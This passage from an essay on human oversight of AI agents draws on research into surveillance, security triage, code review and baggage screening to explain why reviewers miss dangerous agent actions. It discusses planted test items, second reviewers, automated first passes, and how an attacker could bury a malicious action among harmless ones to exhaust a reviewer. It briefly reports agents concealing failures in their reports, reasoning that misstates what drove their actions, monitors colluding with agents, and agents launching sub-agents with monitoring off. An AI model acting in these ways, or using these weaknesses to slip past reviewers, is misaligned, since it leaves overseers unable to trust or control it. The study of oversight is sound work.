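Camera staff can also review recordings, and *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (2018) describes monitors who have to search hours of archived video for a particular event, person or object. A log is much quicker to search if the reviewer knows which word to search for. But reviewers can't find something in either kind of record if it wasn't recorded. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. An agent that works in a database, a chat program and a folder of files may leave traces in all three.

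Text also lacks the movement that helps people notice events on video. The 2018 paper on camera surveillance attributes many failures to long stretches of video in which little changes, so that monitors stop paying attention while still looking at the screen. A person who starts to run on a street will probably still attract attention, but a dangerous command in a log can look almost the same as a harmless one.

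In one browser game, players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analysed some 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed 11.7% of the "obviously destructive" commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. They also blocked the harmless `rm -rf dist/`, which only clears out a folder of generated files, 45% of the time. Many of them may have been reacting to how the command looked.

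Text isn't always worse than video. Schreibers and colleagues cite US highway guidance that people judge traffic less accurately and less reliably from video than from figures describing the same situation. Operators tend to prefer video anyway. But unlike a traffic count, an agent's log contains a great deal that the reviewer doesn't need to know.

### Seeing an action and understanding it

Camera operators need some knowledge to interpret what they see. Schreibers and colleagues mention the layout of the area, the positions of the cameras and the crime that usually happens there. A group of people standing in a street may be worth watching in the middle of the night but not at noon.

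Reviewers of agents need the same sort of background. One command in the game displayed a settings file where some developers keep passwords, and 45.9% of players approved it. As scalex.dev points out, the risk depends on how the user has set up their computer, so players couldn't work out the right answer from the prompt.

But reviewing agents' actions also requires knowledge that watching street scenes mostly doesn't. Anyone can see that a woman has put down a parcel, but a reviewer has to know what a command does before judging whether the agent should run it. The most-missed command in the game, which 64.7% of players approved, had an ordinary-sounding name but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The script was in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks of that type.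 Some players probably never read the log, and others may have read it without understanding it, but the game's figures don't distinguish between these two groups.

If the difficulty in overseeing agents is understanding what they do, expertise should help more than it did in the surveillance experiments, where operators usually judged single scenes no better than students. The silent-defect experiment fits this, since knowing Python helped and experience using agents made no detectable difference. A firm that wants expert reviewers should probably look for people who know the kind of work the agent does.

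### When the agent describes its own work

An agent routinely explains its actions to the reviewer, unlike a person being watched on CCTV. It states its plan, comments on its steps and reports the result, and the reviewer often reads this account before the actions themselves, or instead of them.

Such an account makes automation bias more likely. People can also develop *complacency*, checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked.

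In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarizes it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Aviation faced this problem early. According to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), the arrival of autopilots led some specialists to ask whether computers should monitor the pilots instead of the other way round.

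In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems that both come from where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the monitoring, and it affects experts as well as novices. A developer who has to answer an agent's prompt while working to a deadline is in a similar situation.

People who use AI describe complacency in much the same way. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another barely looked at what a coding agent was doing unless it wasn't working. A third said that finding an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

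Some of this is sensible. Nobody can check everything, and several of the interviewees checked important work more closely and let unimportant work through. But they decided how much to check based on how well things had seemed to go, which is dangerous because things also seem to go well when nobody notices a fault.

### How often do experts correct an AI's account?

In an experiment reported in *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system assessed teaching videos, and experts then said how much they agreed with its outputs, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

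They caught 51% of the false positives, in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, in which it failed to report something that was. The difference makes sense because a false claim gives the reader something to check. The accountant in the sales example faces the harder kind of error, because "Fixed. Leeds now appears in the report" is true but leaves out something important.

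Experts who missed an error usually didn't adopt it. They had already made their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases after a planted error and 17% after a correct output. The researchers classed 17% of the revisions after planted errors as misdirection, or about 11 cases in 312. Forming their own view first may have protected these experts. People who delegate a task to an agent usually haven't done it themselves first, so they have no judgment of their own to compare with the agent's.

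The reported figures don't cover experts who looked for the same errors without an AI's account, so we can't tell how many misses the account caused. Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart recordings is better evidence on this point because, once the AI's advice became poor, people who had judged the recordings before seeing it did better than those who had not.

People don't always defer to a machine, however. Schreibers and colleagues also cite experiments in which traffic operators, who could still see the road themselves, were able to compensate for automatic incident detection that was slow or missed many incidents. A reviewer who has only an agent's summary can't see what the agent did, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites cases in which agents' reports concealed failures or their stated reasoning didn't reflect what had driven their actions. An agent might also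 try to look harmless, as a thief on camera might, and a reviewer who judges by appearances would then do even worse.

### Sorting security alerts

Security analysts' work lies somewhere between watching cameras and overseeing agents. Software monitors an organisation's network and raises an alert when it detects something unusual, and the analyst decides whether the alert signals a real threat. Like a person reviewing approval prompts, the analyst judges machine-generated text, most of which turns out to be harmless.

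The exact share that is harmless is uncertain. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic titled "99% False Positives". That was a qualitative study of analysts' views, so the 99% shouldn't be taken as a measured rate. If 99% of alerts were false, and an analyst spent five minutes on each, they would work for more than eight hours for each real threat they found.

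Hit rates for working analysts are hard to find, partly because employers don't like outsiders in their security centres. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three laboratory tasks designed to imitate analysts' work. In the most informative one, by Sawyer and colleagues, people watched a scrolling list of network connections and had to report any new entry whose addresses and port numbers matched one already on the screen. The researchers varied how fast the entries appeared and how many of them matched.

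| Targets detected by the end of the task | 8 entries a minute | 16 entries a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of entries were targets | about 77.5% | 43.75% |
| 20% of entries were targets | about 77.5% | about 77.5% |

Rarity therefore caused many more misses at the faster pace but hardly any more at the slower one. If that held for agents, people who can read a log at their own speed would be less prone to miss rare events than people watching live or rushing through prompts. This is only one experiment, though, and its rare targets weren't very rare, appearing about every 75 seconds at 16 entries a minute.

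Performance also fell over time, by about 15% on average across the four conditions. But *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports mixed results on a more realistic task spread over three monitors. People got better over time when the difficulty stayed at its maximum, and worse when it rose from minimum to maximum. The improvement probably came from practice. The decline is hard to interpret, because we would expect people to do worse as a task gets harder even if they weren't tiring.

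All of these laboratory tasks differ greatly from the real job. Guidetti and colleagues cite a survey in which military analysts worked 51 hours a week with very few breaks, while participants in one of the laboratory studies worked 40 minutes at a time. Real analysts also have to weigh each alert against everything else happening on the network, much as a reviewer has to read line 6 of the sales example in light of line 5. Matching two addresses doesn't require this use of context. Because the laboratory tasks have a fixed right answer, they also can't show how much two analysts would agree about a doubtful alert.

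### Looking for security flaws in code

Code reviewers are even more like people who audit agents, because they read text at their own pace, can reread it, and need technical knowledge to judge it. But they miss a lot. In a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none of them found all seven.

More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist, which suggests that some of the difference between them was in how readily they reported a flaw rather than in how well they could tell real flaws from false ones.

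The same thing happened in the browser game. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking every command. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

Years of programming may not teach someone to spot a security flaw, which complicates the idea that expertise matters more for overseeing agents than for watching cameras. Ordinary defects make a program do the wrong thing, so programmers notice them when a result looks odd. Code with a security flaw may do all its user asked until somebody attacks it, so a developer can write such code for years without finding out. Camera operators also get little feedback.

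### Four findings from surveillance

| Finding | Evidence from people who oversee agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection falls over time | Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts | Some support for approval prompts, untested for reading logs |
| People miss more when targets are rare | No experiment varied the base rate by itself | Untested, but likely from similar tasks |
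| People overlook what they don't expect | Reviewers often missed evidence that was in front of them, but they were looking for trouble | Untested |
| Trained observers agree more than novices | Experts agreed much better after settling their definitions, but nobody compared them with novices | Untested |

None of the four has been contradicted, but that isn't saying much when three of them have hardly been tested.

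The evidence for a decline over time is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's comparison is open to doubt, and the decline in the game may have had another cause. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end of the session, whether they got through many commands or only a few. If the number of prompts were tiring people, those who answered only a few should have been much less affected, so running out of time explains the pattern at least as well. In the silent-defect experiment, which used finished code, participants did better in the second half of the session, although they had seen their earlier results by then.

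The effect of rarity is the safest of the four to assume applies to overseeing agents, because it appears in so many kinds of search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people labeling images. When only 10% of the images were targets, individuals were more likely than not to miss one, and a majority vote didn't help. If each person independently misses 60% of targets, for example, a majority of three will miss about 65%. The effect also appears in simulated email work, where attacks are more likely to succeed when they make up 1% of messages than when they are more common. It would be surprising if agents' actions were an exception. But the size of the effect may differ, so miss rates from luggage searches shouldn't be used to predict miss rates for people who review agents.

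Testing for blindness to the unexpected would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask people to check a log for one kind of fault, such as wrong figures, and plant a serious problem of another kind, such as a stolen password. The game didn't test for this because players knew they were looking for threats. Neither did Shenoy and colleagues' study, because its auditors were looking for sabotage. Someone who reads a log only to find out why a sales report is wrong has less reason than either group to notice a stolen password.

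The finding that the Manchester operators' ratings agreed more closely was already shaky, since the difference in group size could explain it. Reviewers of agents do have room to agree more. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by how risky they were, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.52. Training might raise that figure by giving everyone the same rules about what an agent may do. A firm can set such rules, for example by deciding whether its agents may use an administrator's password, but the Manchester operators had none to learn because nobody could say which of the people on their screens deserved suspicion.

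## What makes human reviewers more reliable?

A firm can probably improve human review most by giving reviewers fewer, better-chosen actions to check. The best way to find out whether reviewers catch what they should is to plant actions whose correct verdict is already known among the ones they check. More detailed approval prompts and agreed definitions have already helped in work with agents, but most of the evidence for practice, breaks and second reviewers comes from other jobs.

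### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use *threat image projection*. This software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners see threats more often this way, and that the airport can measure each screener's hit rate. Many countries require the system. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their hit rate is too low.

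Baggage screeners usually catch 80% to 90% of projected fake weapons, and they caught 88% at the airport in this study. These rates are hard to reconcile with the miss rates of up to 95% reported elsewhere, unless deliberately hidden weapons are much harder to find than projected ones.

Some of the fake images are easy to recognise. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. The weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images that showed loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed a bag. A screener who learns to spot these flaws can score well without getting any better at finding weapons, and might even start looking for flaws instead of weapons.

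It is less clear whether the fakes help screeners find real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the fakes could help because feedback improves motivation, but their study measured realism, not detection. An airport can't settle the question from its own records, because it doesn't know about the weapons it missed. A proper trial would have people carry real but harmless test objects through checkpoints with and without the system.

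Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from planting dangerous prompts among the real ones. Suppose a reviewer of approval prompts makes as few mistakes as possible and has a d′ of 1.8, like the people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action. If 10 of 510 prompts are dangerous, this reviewer stops about 10% of the dangerous ones. If the firm adds 46 planted prompts, so that a tenth of all prompts are dangerous, the reviewer should stop about 37%, including nearly four of the ten real dangers instead of one. But they would also refuse 1.7% of the harmless prompts, up from 0.1%, because they have become readier to refuse without getting better at recognizing danger. The method also fails if the reviewer can tell which prompts are planted.

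### Planting known items in an agent's stream

In 2026, several groups proposed the same thing for agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors, which it calls canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many planted faults a reviewer catches over time. It also recommends comparing how often the reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong, because a reviewer who never overrules a machine that sometimes errs can't be reviewing it properly.

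In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to test their whole system of review. A company would hide flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among its agents' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which has run similar tests on the automatic reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. US regulators already require a comparable test of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

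To measure how well its human reviewers catch flaws, Anthropic would have to plant flaws in the transcripts that reach them. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after further automatic filtering, people read about 50 of them. A flaw planted in the agents' original work would test the whole system but would seldom reach a person.

If one of the 50 each week were a plant, the company would need almost two years to collect 100 results. Even then, a reviewer who caught 80 of the 100 could have a true hit rate from about 71% to 87%. Five plants a week would produce 100 results in 20 weeks, but would take up a tenth of the reviewers' reading.

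Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has yet run or published such a test on the people who work behind these monitors. Anthropic's experiment used much the same technique, but with hired testers doing a coding job rather than safety reviewers.

A planted action has to look real without doing any damage. That is fairly easy at an approval prompt, where Anthropic changed only the text, but harder in a log, where the action has to fit the surrounding lines. Suppose someone adds the stolen password to a log in which the agent had properly asked the accountant what code 14 meant. A careful reader would wonder why the agent needed the password, and might recognise the plant, just as screeners recognise a fake image when a gun sticks through a shoe. Somebody also has to tell the security team which incidents are fake before they start changing passwords.

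Reviewers may object to the tests as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that testing them is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people learn to game any measure that becomes a target. Reviewers could raise their hit rate by flagging everything, so a firm should record their false alarms too.

### Practice with feedback

Planted items can teach as well as test, provided that reviewers find out what they missed, which real work seldom tells them.

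Feedback may make reviewers more reliable. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did better after seeing their first results, and feedback more than halved the fall in sensitivity in the 18-minute vigilance task. But the silent-defect experiment had no comparison group without feedback, and the vigilance task did not involve agents.

Feedback after every action could make reviewers less reliable, since it seems to strengthen the low-prevalence effect in searches for rare targets. Reviewers would probably do better with separate practice sessions that include many harmful actions, and with feedback at work only on planted items and known mistakes.

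The harmless examples in such a session need as much thought as the harmful ones. A trainer could show the sales log twice, once as it happened and once edited so that the accountant has the authority to let the agent use the administrator's password and tells it to do so. A trainee who flags only the unauthorised version has learned to check what the agent was allowed to do, while one who flags both has learned that passwords look suspicious.

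*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends teaching reviewers what kinds of error to expect and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Both recommendations fit the silent-defect experiment, where the hard part was knowing what to test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking the result by periodically measuring how many planted faults each reviewer catches unaided.

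These are still proposals. To test one, a firm could train half its reviewers, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' d′ a month later. The test should include kinds of harm that the training left out, or it might only show that people remember the examples.

### Breaks and rotation

Guidance for camera control rooms has long dealt with tiredness. *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a guide by the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), has sections on vigilance and shift patterns. CPNI's *Control room design infographic* advises organisations to plan how long staff monitor the screens and how they rotate between tasks. It also recommends a moderate workload, because staff with too much or too little to do are more likely to become stressed or bored, or to make mistakes.

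The evidence for such advice is thin. Schreibers and colleagues recommend frequent breaks for camera operators, based on what they call limited evidence and in line with general guidelines for screen work. *HF Guidelines for the design of CCTV systems* also rates the evidence for some of its guidelines as low. *Optimising CCTV footage review* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008) recommends regular short breaks to maintain vigilance and avoid muscle strain, and suggests a radio to help people stay alert. Breaks may therefore be worth having for the staff's health even if they do little for detection.

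Breaks are also less useful than they sound because the vigilance decrement comes early. Detection typically falls within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, so a break every two hours would come long after most of the decline. However, the specialist camera operators in Donald and colleagues' experiment didn't get worse over 90 minutes, so there was little decline for a break to reverse.

Breaks would probably make reviewers only slightly better at catching dangerous commands in approval prompts. Even if breaks kept Anthropic's testers as alert as they were early in a session, the testers would stop about 17% of dangerous commands, up from 13.6%.

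One drawback of rotation is that the person who takes over may not know what happened earlier. If a new reviewer arrived between lines 5 and 6 of the sales example, they would see an agent open a settings file but wouldn't know that the database had just refused it access. A sensible handover would come at the end of a run, or list everything the agent had been refused. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents, but presents no trial of them.

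### A second reviewer

If two people each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their errors are independent, together they will stop about 25%. That is nearly double the rate for one person, but both will still miss about three-quarters of the dangerous commands (0.864² ≈ 74.6%).

The gain shrinks if both people tend to catch the same things. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, each of them stops 136.

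| How much the two reviewers overlap | Stopped by both | Stopped by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18 | 254 |
| Half of what one stops, the other stops too | 68 | 204 |
| They stop exactly the same commands | 136 | 136 |

Evidence from agent logs is mixed on whether adding reviewers helps. When two people searched 45 logs for faults that an AI model had missed, they found 21 between them. Both had found only five of these, so the second person added a lot. But in one of the sabotaged research records that Shenoy and colleagues gave to auditors, all five auditors missed the same two major faults. Reviewers are especially likely to miss the same fault if the record omits information they need to find it. For example, if a log omits line 5, no reviewer can connect the stolen password with the refusal in that line.

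False alarms also add up. If two or three reviewers worked independently and performed like those of Yan's participants who decided on every action, the result would depend on how the firm combined their answers.

| Rule for stopping an action | Overreach stopped | Required actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 60% | 6% |
| Stop if either of two people objects | 84% | 12% |
| Stop only if both object | 36% | 0.4% |
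| A third person settles disagreements | 65% | 1% |

Many breast-screening programmes use a version of the last rule. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. With Yan's participants, the rule would stop slightly more overreach than one person does, with far fewer false alarms.

But a majority vote would catch fewer dangerous commands if the reviewers were like Anthropic's testers. If three people each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, a majority of them would stop only about 5%, because two would have to object. A firm therefore needs to know roughly how good its reviewers are before it chooses a rule. If each person misses most harmful actions, one objection should be enough to stop an action.

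A second reviewer also roughly doubles the cost, and an agent paused at a prompt has to wait for both reviewers. Each may take less care if they know the other is checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a second person only for consequential actions. That seems right, although I know of no trial that compares one human reviewer with two on the same agent actions.

### An automated first pass

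A firm can give its reviewers less to read instead of adding more reviewers. The simplest way is to have them check a random sample, but this can easily miss rare problems. If one transcript in a thousand contains cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has only about a one in ten chance of seeing a case. CAISI warns that these spot checks may not be enough and recommends AI tools that pick out transcripts for people to read.

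Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and an automatic reviewer flags 89% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. A person then reads about 508 actions instead of 10,000, and the harmful share rises from 0.1% to almost 1.8%. If this person catches 80% of the harmful actions they see, the two together catch about seven of the ten.

A person who read all 10,000 with an 80% hit rate would catch eight, which is more than they would catch with the first pass. But hardly anyone could read that much with the same care. If their hit rate fell below 71%, the first pass would be the better choice.

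When an AI reviewer chooses which actions people see, even a perfect human reviewer can't catch the harmful actions it misses. CAISI therefore found it useful to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers, because it could remove false alarms later but might never learn about the misses. Some of these reviewers flagged every internet search, for example. CAISI also combines the scores of several AI reviewers, which reduces the effect of any one reviewer's occasional mistakes. Its reviewers did better when they knew whether the agent had succeeded and what the intended solution was.

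An automated first pass can miss many of the actions it should stop when the user's instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of Anthropic's auto mode on jobs such as deleting old branches of code or restarting services, with instructions that varied in precision. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that should have been stopped (81%), compared with the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real cases of overstepping. It missed 70% even of those that reached the last stage of its checks. BestHub's account is second-hand, and another Claude model did the labelling with some human verification, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figure. But if a first pass did miss 81%, people who read only what it flagged could catch at most 19%.

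The firm can check for harmful actions that the filter misses by also sending reviewers a few unflagged actions. This will reveal a filter that often misses harm, but probably not one that misses a rare and serious kind. Planting flaws in actions before they reach the filter is a better way to detect those rare misses.

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to ask about larger pieces of work. According to Zhong and colleagues, people switch approval off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs, includes one in which the user approves a plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. But a plan may not mention the step that matters. "Find out which branch has code 14 and add it to the script" would be a good plan for the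 sales report, and the accountant would have approved it without learning anything about the password.

### When more review lets more danger through

An automatic reviewer can be so cautious that it swamps the people behind it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this with a reviewer who gets tired. Their reliability r, which is the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on how many actions ℓ they have already reviewed:

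r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th action. After that, each further action lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th action and stays there.

The model applies this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which need approval or should be blocked. An AI model scores each action for risk, and actions above a chosen cut-off go to the reviewer. The best cut-off lies between one so high that dangerous actions get through unseen and one so low that the reviewer becomes too tired to catch them.

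| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 actions and a cautious system sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has seen about 44, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until there are around 100 harmless ones. By about 250, the reviewer is exhausted under both systems, and the attack succeeds about 80% of the time. These figures apply only if the malicious action reaches the reviewer, and a system that sends fewer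 actions also makes it easier for an attacker to disguise a malicious action so that it skips review.

No human reviewers took part in this work. The formula assumes that people tire, so it can't be evidence that they do, and nobody has fitted it to data from people who review agents. The kappa of 0.52 for these 125 actions, quoted earlier as agreement between reviewers, measures agreement between three personas played by a language model. An actual AI model produced the risk scores, but one author decided which actions counted as dangerous.

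The model's assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also far too generous, because Anthropic's testers missed a lot even early in a session. Two-thirds of the actions in the model are dangerous, whereas nearly all actions in real work are harmless. A real reviewer would use up most of their attention on harmless actions, so sending them fewer might help more than it does in the model. The model is a good reason to measure how a reviewer's hit rate changes with the number of actions they check, but its percentages aren't a guide to how many actions a firm should send.

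Capacity is a problem even if reviewers don't tire. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags, people would need 100 weeks to read them at 50 a week. The company could presumably speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not enough.

### How much review does an agent need?

The amount of review needed also depends on how well an agent's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and said how confident it was. A rule then determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. For each system, the paper's framework, READY, searches for the rule that requires the least review while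 making the clinician and agent together reliable enough, then tests that rule on new cases.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any human review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases people must review to reach 76% reliability | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate, but one would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases than the other. A hospital that compared them only on accuracy would miss this difference. The most likely explanation is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

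Both review rates seem high for such a small improvement. If clinicians corrected every mistake they saw, reviewing a random 12% or 13% of cases would raise either system to 76% on average. READY requires more review because the new cases must provide statistical support for the target. The figures also depend on assumptions about the reviewers, since READY's user must specify a model of human oversight. If real clinicians missed half the errors that reached them, as people often do with agents' finished work, a hospital that assumed perfect reviewers would fall short of its target.

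### Why not leave it to the machine?

If adding people to auto mode raises the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%, a firm should probably stop asking people to review routine commands in a coding session. People do this job badly and dislike it, and it leaves them less attention for decisions where they might do better.

Human reviewers might do better where the answer depends on what somebody wanted. Auto mode did worst on vague instructions, which the person who gave them can often clarify in a sentence. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they check and might even collude with them. OpenAI's agents have also launched other agents with monitoring switched off. A person who reads an independent record of what happened might notice this.

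*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight is still needed, though some people expect it to become unnecessary once AI systems' goals reliably match their users'. The paper points out that nobody has shown how to build such systems, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. It also argues that training on human approval could make the problem worse, because if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, agents trained on their approvals may learn to sound confident.

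The case for human review is strongest when a decision is rare and hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never leave to an agent, such as whether to start a large training run, deploy a new model internally or shut agents down. These decisions are few enough that someone can spend hours on each, so fatigue and the difficulty of spotting rare problems among many routine actions hardly matter.

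Automated systems should still act first when speed matters. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An automatic pause would have stopped the agent while that person reviewed its behaviour.

A reviewer with hours to spare can still simply agree with the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart recordings supports this. Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed proposals among the reserved decisions and counting how many the people in charge reject. Because such decisions are rare, a company would have to stage many of them to get a usable rejection rate, and its executives might soon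 suspect a test whenever a proposal looked odd.
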